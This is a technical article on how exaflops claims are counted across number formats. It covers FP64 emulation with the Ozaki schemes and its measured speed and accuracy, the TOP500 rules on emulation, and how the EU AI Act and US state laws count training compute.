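Governments and companies also add up exaflops across whole countries. According to news reports in 2023, China had 197 exaflops of computing power and aimed to reach 300 by 2025. Eadline (2023) pointed out in *ExaFLOPS; You Keep Using That Word* that the entire TOP500 then totalled 5.24 exaflop/s. China would have needed more than 18,000 machines of average TOP500 speed to reach 197 exaflops. Addison Snell of the research firm Intersect360 suggested that the figure probably covered the data centres of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and may have counted single- or mixed-precision operations.

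The reports didn't state the number format, so the amount of hardware is very uncertain. Reaching 197 exaflop/s would take 2.9 million H100s at their FP32 vector peak, 199,000 at their dense 16-bit peak or 50,000 at their sparse FP8 peak.

A national total also adds together machines that have never worked on a common problem. Eadline calls this an "aggregate" figure, as opposed to the "achieved" figure from a benchmark run. In Eadline's analogy, about 900,000 ordinary cars have the combined horsepower of a Saturn V rocket but can't reach the Moon.

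The British government aims to have 420 "AI exaflops" of public research computing by 2030, up from about 21 in 2025. Nearly all of the 2025 capacity is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 GPUs of the same type as JUPITER's. Their combined sparse FP8 peak is 21.6 exaflop/s, so the target is probably based on that format. Reaching 420 exaflop/s with the same GPUs would take about 106,000 in total. An exaflops target with no fixed format becomes easier to meet with every new generation of chips. If the government counted sparse FP4 instead of FP8, for example, 8,400 Rubin GPUs, or 117 racks, would be enough.

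NVIDIA's own total for Europe has the same weakness. Shah (2026), in *NVIDIA Unveils 35 AI Supercomputers Across Europe and Vera Rubin Platform*, reports that the company announced 35 new machines in 23 countries with a combined total of over 800 "AI exaflops". If some of those machines use older chips, the total probably adds FP8 figures to FP4 ones. A single planned site in Japan with 27,500 Rubin GPUs would therefore not necessarily be bigger than the European machines combined, even though its sparse FP4 peak would be 1,375 exaflop/s.

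### The case for quoting low-precision peaks

Customers for AI systems hardly use FP64, so vendors have a good reason not to advertise FP64 speeds. Lockwood, who has worked on AI supercomputers at Microsoft, writes that these machines "aren't designed to run HPL". The models trained on these H100 clusters used 16-bit precision, and Lockwood finds it fairer to compare the clusters with Frontier in BF16.

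An FP64 ranking can put AI chips in the wrong order. The B300 has about a fiftieth of the H100's FP64 matrix peak, but its dense FP8 peak, which Matsuoka gives as 5 petaflop/s, is 2.5 times as high. A company that replaced its H100s with the same number of B300s would have a much faster machine for training in FP8 but would fall most of the way down the TOP500. HPL can also undervalue new chips for scientific work. Lockwood points out that Blackwell systems rank higher on HPCG, which depends on memory speed, than on the TOP500, and that most scientific programs are also limited by memory.

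This is a strong argument for publishing FP8 and FP4 peaks, because buyers who run models in those formats need them. It doesn't justify dividing those peaks by another machine's HPL score, since El Capitan can do FP8 arithmetic too. It also supports dense FP8 peaks better than sparse FP4 ones. A dense FP8 peak is an upper limit on the speed of work that many developers do every day. A sparse FP4 peak applies only to models that tolerate 4-bit numbers and the required pattern of zeros, and NVIDIA's Rubin specifications list it under inference (running a finished model), with the lower dense figure under training.

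Eadline proposes that anyone quoting FLOPS state the precision, the type of program and whether the machine achieved the speed in a run. EuroHPC JU's press release about JUPITER gives most of this information in one sentence.

### Five facts needed to convert a claim

To convert an announced figure into another format, a reader needs to know five things about it.

1. **Number format.** The ratio between two formats has to come from the specifications of the particular chip. Going from FP8 to 16-bit halves the speed on the H100 and cuts it by a factor of 4.4 on Rubin.
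2. **Dense or sparse.** To get a dense figure, divide a sparse one by 2 for the H100, but by 1.43 for Rubin in FP4.
3. **Peak or measured.** A peak converts only into another peak. Turning it into an HPL score requires a guess at efficiency, and among the top five machines on the TOP500 this ranges from 51% to 82%.
4. **Chip count and model.** Dividing the total by the number of chips gives a rate per chip, which often matches just one line of the specifications and so reveals a format that the announcement left out. Oracle's 16 zettaflops show why the model matters as well.
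5. **Matrix or vector unit.** A narrower format isn't always faster if it runs on a different unit. Buntz timed the multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an A100 and found FP16 about 15 times as fast as FP64, but FP32 slightly slower than FP64. The likely reason is that the FP64 multiplication ran on the A100's matrix units and the FP32 one on its vector units, which have the same peak of 19.5 teraflop/s.

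## Can low-precision chips stand in for double-precision ones, and would the TOP500 count the result?

Low-precision chips can stand in for double-precision ones in large matrix multiplications. Software can build an FP64-accurate product out of many 8-bit ones, and on recent AI chips this is often faster than using the chip's own FP64 units. But most simulation programs spend their time on other kinds of arithmetic, and researchers disagree about how much emulation can help those programs. The TOP500's rules exclude emulation that uses integer arithmetic and, on a strict reading, emulation that uses FP8 too.

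Emulation, unlike the iterative refinement in HPL-MxP, computes the matrix product itself to FP64 accuracy, so a program that multiplies large FP64 matrices can use it without changing its method.

### Chips with less FP64

The figures below for NVIDIA's V100 to B200 come from Dongarra and colleagues, and those for the B300 and Rubin come from Matsuoka. The figures for the MI455X, an AMD AI chip, come from *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, a November 2026 study by Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, all of whom work at AMD. The last column is calculated by division.

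| Chip | Native FP64 peak, teraflop/s | Memory speed, terabytes per second | FP64 operations per byte fetched |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 7.8 | 0.9 | 8.7 |
| A100 | 19.5 | 2.0 | 9.8 |
| H200 | 67 | 4.8 | 14 |
| B200 | 40 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| B300 | 1.3 | 8.0 | 0.16 |
| Rubin | 33 | 22 | 1.5 |
| MI455X | 5 | 23.3 | 0.21 |

Peak FP64 performance drops most sharply from the B200 to the B300. According to *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (Mukunoki, Nagoya University, 2025), a 72-GPU GB200 rack peaks at 2,880 teraflop/s in FP64, while a GB300 rack with the same number of GPUs peaks at 100 teraflop/s.

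Rubin restores much of the native speed, but NVIDIA also lists about 200 teraflop/s for "emulated" FP64 matrix multiplication. Like an HPL-MxP score, this is a credited rate, which doesn't count the 8-bit operations the chip uses to get the answer. A peak of one exaflop/s takes 5,000 Rubin GPUs by the emulated figure and about 30,300 by the native one.

AMD's MI455X has little FP64 capability, while its MI430X, due in 2027, keeps what Świrydowicz and colleagues call "substantial hardware-based FP64 throughput". They don't give a number. Matsuoka reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission has named emulation as its fallback for FP64-accurate computing on AI-centred hardware.

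Emulation is practical because 8-bit arithmetic has become much faster than FP64. According to *Performance and Numerical Aspects of Decompositional Factorizations with FP64 Floating-Point Emulation* (2025), 8-bit integer (INT8) multiplication was about 30 times as fast as FP64 in the H100 generation and is well over 100 times as fast in the B200 generation. A program can therefore replace each FP64 multiplication with dozens of INT8 ones and still finish sooner.

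### Slicing the numbers

Katsuhisa Ozaki and colleagues proposed the original method, now called Ozaki Scheme I, in 2012. It works like long multiplication with larger digits. Suppose a machine can multiply only two-digit numbers and we want 4321 × 8765. We split each number into two-digit pieces, so that 4321 = 43 × 100 + 21 and 8765 = 87 × 100 + 65, and then multiply each piece of the first number by each piece of the second.

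| Pieces | Product | Shift | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 × 87 | 3,741 | × 10,000 | 37,410,000 |
| 43 × 65 | 2,795 | × 100 | 279,500 |
| 21 × 87 | 1,827 | × 100 | 182,700 |
| 21 × 65 | 1,365 | × 1 | 1,365 |
| Total | | | 37,873,565 |

The total is exact. The last product contributes 0.004% of it, so a program that needed only four correct digits could skip that multiplication.

For a matrix product AB, the software cuts every entry of both matrices into slices in the same way. The leading slices of A form one matrix, the next slices form another, and so on, and likewise for B. The chip's matrix unit multiplies slice matrices of A by slice matrices of B, and the software shifts the results and adds them. An INT8 slice holds about 7 bits of the original number. The product of two such slices has at most 14 bits, so a 32-bit running total can add over 100,000 of them without rounding.

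An FP64 significand has 53 bits, which takes eight 7-bit slices. Multiplying every slice of one input by every slice of the other would take 64 products, but many of them affect only digits beyond the end of an FP64 number. Skipping those leaves s(s + 1)/2 products for s slices, or 36 for eight. Each additional slice adds seven bits, so it should reduce the error by a factor of about 2^7 = 128. *Emulating DGEMM and ZGEMM with INT8 Matrix Engines on Intel Arc GPUs* (2026) reports an error of 2.2 × 10^−13 with six slices (21 products) and 1.7 × 10^−15 with seven (28 products), a reduction by a factor of about 130.

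### Rebuilding a product from remainders

Ozaki Scheme II, which Ozaki, Yuki Uchino and Toshiyuki Imamura published in 2025, uses remainders instead of slices. To multiply 12 by 25, for example, the method can use the divisors 7, 11 and 13, no two of which share a common factor. For each divisor, or modulus, it finds the remainders of 12 and 25, multiplies them, and takes the remainder of the product.

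| Modulus | Remainder of 12 | Remainder of 25 | Their product | Remainder of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 6 |
| 11 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 13 | 12 | 12 | 144 | 1 |

The answer must leave remainders of 6, 3 and 1 when divided by 7, 11 and 13 respectively. The numbers that leave 6 when divided by 7 are 6, 13, 20 and so on, and the first of them to leave 3 when divided by 11 is 69. Adding 77 (7 × 11) changes neither remainder, so the candidates are 69, 146, 223 and 300. Of these, only 300 leaves 1 when divided by 13.

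According to the Chinese remainder theorem, exactly one whole number from 0 to 1,000 has any given set of these three remainders, because 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001. A true answer of 1,301 would have the same remainders as 300, so the method would wrongly return 300. The product of the moduli must therefore exceed the largest possible result.

Before taking remainders, the software scales the matrix entries into integers. The product of two 53-bit integers has up to 106 bits, and adding up thousands of such products requires another dozen or so. Sixteen moduli that fit in 8 bits give a range of about 125 bits, which is enough for FP64 accuracy.

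Scheme II needs only one INT8 matrix product per modulus, so its work grows in proportion to the number of moduli, while Scheme I's work grows with the square of the number of slices. *Emulating DGEMM and ZGEMM with INT8 Matrix Engines on Intel Arc GPUs* reports that, on an Intel B60, Scheme I needed 36 to 45 INT8 products for the accuracy that Scheme II reached with 15 or 16, and took 2.3 to 2.9 times as long. For matrices of 4,096 rows or more, the chip's native FP64 used 4.4 to 12 times as much energy as Scheme II.

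NVIDIA also cut INT8 speed on the B300, from about 4,500 trillion operations per second on the B200 to 330. Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura therefore adapted Scheme II to FP8 in *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization*. An FP8 number has too few significant bits to hold a whole remainder, so the software stores each remainder in two pieces, which takes more multiplications. By Matsuoka's count, r moduli need 3r + 1 FP8 products, or 37 for 12 moduli.

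### Measured speeds

Świrydowicz and colleagues timed Scheme II on three GPUs using GEMMul8, the open-source program from RIKEN. The GB300 is the server version of the B300, and the MI355X is AMD's current chip with strong FP64. The table gives credited teraflop/s for n × n matrices, averaged over 50 runs, with the speed relative to native FP64 in brackets.

| GPU | n | Native FP64 | INT8, 16 moduli | FP8, 12 moduli |
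|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI355X | 1,024 | 38.3 | 6.7 (0.17×) | – |
| MI355X | 32,768 | 66.3 | 134.4 (2.0×) | – |
| B200 | 1,024 | 27.1 | 7.7 (0.29×) | 6.1 (0.22×) |
| B200 | 32,768 | 36.1 | 126.6 (3.5×) | 66.8 (1.9×) |
| GB300 | 1,024 | 1.05 | 3.2 (3.1×) | 4.6 (4.4×) |
| GB300 | 32,768 | 1.10 | 9.1 (8.2×) | 74.2 (67×) |

Emulation is much slower than native FP64 on small matrices, except on the GB300. Computing the remainders and rebuilding the answer takes time proportional to n², while the multiplications take time proportional to n³, so the overhead becomes a smaller share of the total as n grows. On the MI355X and B200, 16-modulus emulation matched the speed of native FP64 at around n = 4,096.

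The 67-fold gain on the GB300 is mostly due to its very slow native FP64. With FP8 emulation, the GB300 is about twice as fast as a B200 running native FP64, but still much slower than a B200 running INT8 emulation. A laboratory that needs large FP64 matrix products would do better with the older B200.

Large INT8 runs reached a little under half the speed estimated by dividing the INT8 peak by 16. For FP8 on the GB300, Świrydowicz and colleagues calculate a theoretical limit of 641 times native speed, which looks far too high. They count one FP8 product per modulus where Matsuoka counts three, and they use a peak of 10 petaflop/s, which Matsuoka lists as the chip's sparse peak. With 37 products and the dense peak of 5 petaflop/s, the limit is 135 teraflop/s, or about 100 times native speed. The measured speed of 74.2 teraflop/s is 55% of that limit, and the B200's FP8 result is also 55%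 of its limit.

Emulation also uses a lot of memory. For matrices with 40,960 rows, A, B and their product occupy about 37.5 gigabytes. Scheme II added 64 gigabytes with 12 INT8 moduli and 83 with 16, for a total of 2.6 to 3.1 times the native requirement. These amounts match one byte per modulus for every entry of all three matrices, plus a four-byte running total. The FP8 version needs nearly twice the extra memory of the 16-modulus INT8 one, which brings its total to about five times native. This overhead comes from how the software works, and a program that split, multiplied and rebuilt one small block at a time could keep most of the remainders on the chip instead of in main memory.

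Emulation also loses more speed when a matrix doesn't divide evenly into the blocks that the matrix unit handles, as with 4,097 rows. On the MI355X, such sizes slowed the native product by less than 5% but could slow the emulated one by more than 25%, because emulation repeats the wasted work for every modulus.

### Accuracy and its weak point

In January 2026, Nicholas Malaya of AMD, who later co-wrote the November study, said that emulation worked well for HPL but that "suddenly it starts to break down" on less well-conditioned problems, such as those in materials science and combustion (TechBriefly, 2026). The study's tests of single matrix multiplications don't support this. Świrydowicz and colleagues multiplied matrices with condition numbers from 1 to 10^17 and found that, with enough slices or moduli, the results of both schemes stayed close to native FP64 whatever the condition number.

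That comparison shows only that emulated and native products agree. For the most sensitive matrices, both could be far from the exact answer. The comparison also does not settle Malaya's point about complete programs, because small differences can build up over a solver's many steps.

Extreme scaling does break emulation. Take the row (1, 1) and the column (1, 1), whose product is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. Now multiply the first entry of the row by a million and divide the second by a million, and do the reverse to the column:

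(1,000,000 × 0.000001) + (0.000001 × 1,000,000) = 1 + 1 = 2

Native floating point gets this right because every number has its own exponent. Emulation uses a single scale for each row or column. If it keeps four digits below the largest entry, it stores the row as (1,000,000, 0) and the column as (0, 1,000,000), and computes their product as 0.

Świrydowicz and colleagues did the same to random matrices, multiplying the columns of A by random powers of two between 2^−m and 2^m and dividing the matching rows of B by the same amounts. Native FP64 was unaffected. Scheme II lost some accuracy even at modest values of m, and the overall size of its answer was visibly wrong from about m = 34, when entries in a single row can differ by a factor of 10^20. Few programs have rows that uneven, but a row combining pressures of 100,000 pascals with lengths of a millionth of a metre would already span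 eleven powers of ten, so rescaling the data before multiplying would be wise.

Software can also detect such rows and send them to the native FP64 units, as Matsuoka's proposal does. On a B300 those units run at 1.3 teraflop/s, so a program that often relied on them would lose most of the gain. Malaya's other objection is that NVIDIA's emulation doesn't fully follow the floating-point standard, because it ignores details such as the difference between positive and negative zero and the special codes for infinite or invalid results. Programs often use those codes to detect that a calculation has gone wrong.

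For each emulation setting, the three GPUs gave bit-identical results, while their native FP64 results differed slightly, and more so for sensitive matrices. Native FP64 rounds after each addition, so its result depends on the order in which a chip adds the products, whereas the integer sums inside Scheme II are exact in any order. Identical results make it easier to check one machine's output against another's, although they can still be wrong.

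### How much of science is matrix multiplication?

Świrydowicz and colleagues conclude more broadly that large, dense matrix multiplication dominates less than 10% of scientific computing. They profiled 47 test cases on AMD's MI350X and MI355X, drawn from eleven applications and benchmarks in areas including fluid dynamics, molecular dynamics and neutron transport. FP64 matrix multiplication was not dominant in ten of the eleven. The exception is evidently rocHPL, AMD's version of HPL.

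That percentage is weak evidence about the field because it gives equal weight to each program on a short list that AMD chose. The list includes a pure memory-speed test but no quantum chemistry. *Ozaki 2.5* (2026), a companion to Matsuoka's paper, records the matrix multiplications in four kinds of calculation that rely on them, including coupled-cluster theory, a standard method in chemistry. Still, HPCG results and the simulations described by Dongarra suggest that large dense products are the exception in simulation.

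Cutting FP64 can slow even simulations that are now limited by memory bandwidth, although many people assume it does them little harm. A program is limited by memory bandwidth when it performs fewer operations per byte than the chip can, a figure given in the last column of this section's first table. Cutting FP64 lowers the chip's figure, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck for more programs. Świrydowicz and colleagues divided their test cases into 131 separate calculations and projected that about 50 would switch from being limited by memory to being limited by arithmetic on Rubin, and about 100 on AMD's own MI455X.

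Matsuoka agrees about the problem and gives a similar example. Updating a grid cell from its neighbours, as in simulations of heat or airflow, takes about half an operation per byte. The B300's memory could supply data for 4 teraflop/s of this work, but its FP64 units can perform only 1.3. The dispute is over whether the chip's FP8 units can do this work instead.

### Matsuoka's case for FP8

In *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, Matsuoka of RIKEN argues that low-precision chips can stand in for double-precision ones in a wide range of programs. The argument starts from a standard classification of scientific computing into basic types of calculation. If software can express each type as matrix multiplications, FP8 units can do most of its arithmetic through Scheme II, and the same holds for larger programs built from those types. For example, the grid update applies the same weights at every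 cell, so a program can put the weights in a small matrix and multiply it by blocks of cells.

The formal claim is narrower than the paper's title, which, Matsuoka writes, "names the research program". It covers only calculations dominated by matrix work, under stated conditions on storage, accuracy and the overlap of different steps. Other hardware would still handle integer steps, some 32-bit sums, and rows whose entries differ too much in size.

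A mathematical model estimates the speed of each type of calculation from four costs of emulation:

- the number of FP8 products, 3r + 1
- the extra memory traffic from storing remainders
- the time to rebuild each result
- the time to split each input into remainders

The paper lacked the last of these until three NVIDIA engineers pointed out the omission in a technical review. It matters most when a program uses each number only a few times, because splitting the number then takes longer than the arithmetic.

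The model's upper limit for emulated FP64 is the dense FP8 peak divided by the number of products:

B300: 5,000 ÷ 37 ≈ 135 teraflop/s
Rubin: 17,500 ÷ 37 ≈ 473 teraflop/s

Both are far above what the grid update can use, so if the other three overheads are small enough, memory becomes the bottleneck again and the lack of native FP64 no longer matters. To keep the memory overhead down, the program must create, use and discard the remainders on the chip. Under the best assumptions, Matsuoka projects that B300 and Rubin match or beat the H100 on every workload in the paper. Under less optimistic assumptions about splitting overhead, they come within 7% of what the H100's performance would imply.

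Matsuoka concedes several exceptions. One is large dense matrix multiplication, which should reach only about half the limit, or 235 teraflop/s on Rubin, because the chip has to split the same numbers repeatedly. The 55% that Świrydowicz and colleagues measured on the GB300 is close to this, although GEMMul8 may lose time for other reasons.

The results are worse for three-dimensional Fourier transforms, which break data on a grid into waves and are common in physics codes. For a 1,024 × 1,024 × 1,024 grid on a B300, the modelled time is 63 to 87 milliseconds, compared with 12.9 milliseconds if memory speed were the only limit. That is still 1.3 to 1.9 times as fast as the chip's native FP64. Matsuoka proposes hardware changes to close most of the gap, starting with bringing back the B200's fast INT8 units.

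Multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector, the main step in HPCG, also falls back to the native FP64 units, because splitting the numbers currently takes too long. Many real simulations depend on this step, but they may lose little speed because memory bandwidth also limits it. Each non-zero entry typically takes 12 bytes (an 8-byte value and a 4-byte position) and leads to two operations. At 8 terabytes per second, memory can therefore support only about 1.3 teraflop/s, which is roughly the B300's native FP64 peak.

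### What would settle it

Matsuoka's speeds are projections, and *Ozaki 2.5* describes its rates as modelled, "not a measured kernel". Świrydowicz and colleagues took measurements, but of existing software that writes its remainders to main memory, a step Matsuoka proposes to avoid. AMD has a commercial interest in the answer, since the study ends by arguing for chips like the MI430X, and RIKEN's researchers helped invent Scheme II.

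NVIDIA's figure of 200 teraflop/s for Rubin is 42% of the model's limit of 473 teraflop/s. Matsuoka suggests that NVIDIA used matrices of moderate size, for which splitting takes up much of the time. A simple way to test this would be to time emulated multiplication on Rubin over a range of matrix sizes. If Matsuoka is right, the speed should rise with matrix size, and better software could speed up multiplication of moderate-sized matrices by a factor of 1.8 to 2.2.

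The GB300 results already provide such a test for current software, and they are less favourable than the model. Matsuoka estimates that splitting stops being the main limit on the GB300 at a matrix size of around 350. In the AMD tests, FP8 emulation with 12 moduli was still slower than native FP64 at a matrix size of 384. It reached 31 teraflop/s at 4,096 and was still gaining speed at 32,768. Software that keeps the remainders on the chip might do much better, but confirming that would require building and timing it.

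Finding out whether emulation can replace FP64 hardware for simulation in general would require testing complete programs, such as a fluid simulation and a sparse equation solver, because even a perfect multiplication routine wouldn't show this. Each program would run twice on the same B300 or Rubin chip, once with native FP64 and once with emulation throughout, to the same final accuracy. Comparing those times with times on an FP64-rich chip, such as the H100 or MI430X, would show what users lose. Matsuoka plans to publish measurements in a third part of the series, and AMD plans to compare native, mixed-precision and emulated arithmetic when the MI430X arrives.

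Argonne National Laboratory's *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation* may be a more neutral source. The project aims to find out when NVIDIA's emulation is safe and when its overhead is too high. It cites speed-ups of up to 13.2 times for FP64 matrix multiplication and will measure how they depend on the range of the input numbers.

### Emulated LINPACK runs

HPL suits emulation very well because nearly all of its arithmetic is large matrix multiplication. Its random entries are also similar in size, so it never tests the scaling weakness. In late 2024, Dongarra and four NVIDIA co-authors made a preliminary HPL run on a B200 and also tried an emulated version, using Scheme I with seven INT8 slices.

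| B200 setting | Native HPL, teraflop/s | Emulated HPL, teraflop/s | Native, gigaflop/s per watt | Emulated, gigaflop/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest speed | 34.5 | 68.4 | 41.7 | 71.3 |
| Highest efficiency | 23.1 | 53.4 | 51.4 | 82.1 |

Emulation doubled the speed, and the emulated result is 71% above the chip's native FP64 peak. On a TOP500 entry, Rmax would exceed Rpeak.

NVIDIA has since made emulation easy to use. Its *Release Notes* list emulation as a new feature in version 25.04 of its HPL program, and in October 2025 the company added it to cuBLAS, the library that many scientific programs call for matrix products. In the documentation for its benchmark package, NVIDIA warns that native HPL will be slow on the B300 and offers emulation on that chip.

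### The TOP500's ban

The TOP500 submission rules exclude "methods that emulate floating-point arithmetic in software using integer arithmetic". That clearly rules out the INT8 versions of both schemes, including the B200 run above.

The organisers probably added this clause some time between 2007 and 2026. Netlib's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Linpack Benchmark and Top500*, last updated in May 2007, bans Strassen's method and requires 64-bit arithmetic but doesn't mention emulation. The clause is in the 2026 call for entries.

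A strict reading of the rules excludes FP8 emulation too, though the organisers don't appear to have ruled on it publicly. The rules require (2/3)n³ + O(n²) double-precision operations, and an FP8 run would replace nearly all of those with about 37 times as many 8-bit ones. A site could argue that FP8 is a floating-point format, so its multiplications aren't "integer arithmetic", and that its answer passes the same accuracy check as everyone else's. But Scheme II still uses integer arithmetic to form the remainders and rebuild the results. The organisers have the final say, because sites that submit results must accept their discretion over what to list.

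The ruling would matter for new machines. A GB300 rack has a native FP64 peak of about 0.1 petaflop/s, while 500th place on the list now requires 2.857. Świrydowicz and colleagues measured 74.2 teraflop/s per GPU, and at that rate the rack's 72 GPUs could together multiply matrices at 5.3 petaflop/s. If emulated HPL ran at a little over half that speed, a single rack would be fast enough for the list.

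The best argument for counting such a run is that HPL is supposed to measure how fast a machine solves equations to FP64 accuracy, and emulation gives the user the same answer sooner. But the TOP500 says its restrictions keep results comparable across all computers, and emulation would weaken the link between a machine's score and its speed on other FP64 work. A B300 machine could move far up the list while the many programs that can't use emulation still ran at 1.3 teraflop/s per chip. If the organisers wanted to recognise emulated runs, a separate column would let readers see both speeds.

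## How do legal thresholds count the operations in a training run?

AI laws count every operation equally, whether it uses 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. The main threshold in the EU's AI Act is 10^25 operations, and the thresholds in California's and New York's laws are 10^26. All three are totals for training a model, not speeds. A developer can estimate the total from the model's design or from the chips' speed and running time. The second method requires a peak rate, and choosing the wrong one can change the estimate by a factor of four or more.

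### What the texts say

The AI Act's *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model for serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can contest the classification, and the Commission can apply it to models below the threshold.

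Article 3 of the AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". The definition sets no minimum width, so it covers FP4 as well as FP64. Read literally, "assignment" would include copying a number from one place to another, although neither of the Commission's counting methods includes that. The definition doesn't cover integer arithmetic, which could matter if developers trained models in INT8.

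Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), "all operations should be counted equally, independently of floating-point precision". The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and its power to fine developers began on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The guidelines also use a lower figure, 10^23 operations, as a sign that a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose at all.

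California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The current text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording. Both derive from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order set a separate threshold for computing clusters, based on speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

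| Text | Threshold | Operations counted | Adjustment for number format |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the 2025 guidelines | 10^25 | Floating-point | None; the guidelines rule it out |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Integer or floating-point | None |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Integer or floating-point | None |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Integer or floating-point | None |

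Lawmakers amended two of these texts in 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, changed many parts of the AI Act but not Article 51. New York's governor signed amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original version, also published by the New York State Senate, set its threshold at 10^26 "computational operations" and applied only if the computing cost more than $100 million, a condition that the amended version omits.

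### Counting from the model

The Commission's guidelines accept two ways of estimating training compute. For many language models, the simpler one needs only the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), P, and the number of tokens in the training data, D:

training compute ≈ 6 × P × D

The 6 is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiply-add, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass needs two multiply-adds per parameter, or 4 FLOP, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to calculate how to change the parameter.

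Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same total in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), well above the EU threshold and well below the American ones. The formula has no term for the chip, its speed or its number format, so the total would be the same if Meta had trained the model in FP8 or FP4. Meta could also have calculated the total before training began. This is useful under the California and New York laws, which cover developers who have started training a model and intend to use enough computing power to exceed the threshold.

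The formula's result for a mixture-of-experts model depends on which parameters are counted, because each token passes through only some of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters used for each token gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, while counting all of them gives 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold. The Commission offers the formula only for "some dense" language models, in which every token uses every parameter.

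The formula also leaves out most of the work of attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the earlier ones. The guidelines say this is negligible if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the context length, the number of tokens the model handles at once. Practically every language model passes that test. But the paper the guidelines cite, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), compares the context length with the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside the model. That is a much stricter condition. By the paper's accounting, attention adds roughly this share to the total:

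context length ÷ (12 × width)

Llama 3.1's largest version has a width of 16,384. Attention adds about 4% to the simple formula's count with a context of 8,192 tokens, but 67% with 131,072 tokens. Meta used long contexts only in a late stage of the run, so the formula works well for that model. A developer who trained mainly on long documents would have to count attention separately.

### Counting from the chips

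The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time in seconds × peak rate per chip × utilisation

Take 10,000 H100s that train a model in 16-bit arithmetic for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, at 40% of their dense 16-bit peak:

10,000 × 7,776,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The chip's data sheet lists several other peaks. The table shows the result of using one of them in the same calculation and leaving everything else unchanged.

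| Peak used | Teraflop/s per chip | Estimated total, FLOP | Thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 matrix | 67 | 2.1 × 10^24 | Neither 10^25 nor 10^26 |
| FP16 or BF16, dense (correct) | 990 | 3.1 × 10^25 | EU |
| FP8, dense | 1,979 | 6.2 × 10^25 | EU |
| FP8, sparse | 3,958 | 1.2 × 10^26 | EU, California and New York |

Counting the run's operations from the sparse FP8 peak, the figure most likely to appear in an announcement, would wrongly bring the run under both American laws. The run would wrongly escape the EU's presumption if the count used the FP64 peak, which is closest to a TOP500 score. The European Commission allows an error of 30% of the reported estimate, and all three wrong peaks produce errors far larger than that.

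The guidelines don't include an instruction to use the dense peak for the run's number format, but their worked examples use it. The figures are 300 teraflop/s for the A100 (rounded) and 989 teraflop/s for the H100, which are the dense 16-bit peaks. A sparse peak would make no sense here because half of the operations it counts never take place.

One of the examples shows how rough this method can be even with a sensible peak. An unnamed language model with a billion parameters was trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the 6 × P × D formula, that total would require about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as any other model on the Commission's list. Either the chips ran at far below 50% utilisation, or they spent much of the time on other work, such as running a larger model for the small one to learn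 from. The error doesn't matter much for this model, but a similar error near 10^25 FLOP could decide whether the extra obligations apply.

### Utilisation in real runs

Utilisation can be defined in two ways, which give different operation counts. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. Hardware utilisation includes these repeated operations, while model utilisation includes only the operations the training calculation requires. For Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, the two figures were 57.8% and 46.2%. The Commission lets developers leave out recomputation, so model utilisation is the right figure for the legal count. Using hardware utilisation would have overstated PaLM's total by 25%.

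When training the largest Llama 3.1 model in BF16, Meta measured model utilisation of 43% on 8,192 H100s and 41% on 16,384. Utilisation fell to 38% with very long contexts. The 40% in the worked example is therefore realistic for a large 16-bit run, and the 50% in the Commission's examples looks high.

In FP8, the share of peak tends to be lower. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million chip-hours for the main training run on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same FP8 and 16-bit peaks. Dividing the total from the formula by that time gives the average speed:

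3.3 × 10^24 ÷ (2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600) ≈ 343 teraflop/s per chip

That is 17% of the dense FP8 peak, or 35% of the dense 16-bit peak. The true shares are a little higher because the formula omits most of the attention work. El Capitan reaches a low share of its FP16 peak because data movement speeds up less than arithmetic does, and this probably also explains much of the gap between FP8 and 16-bit utilisation.

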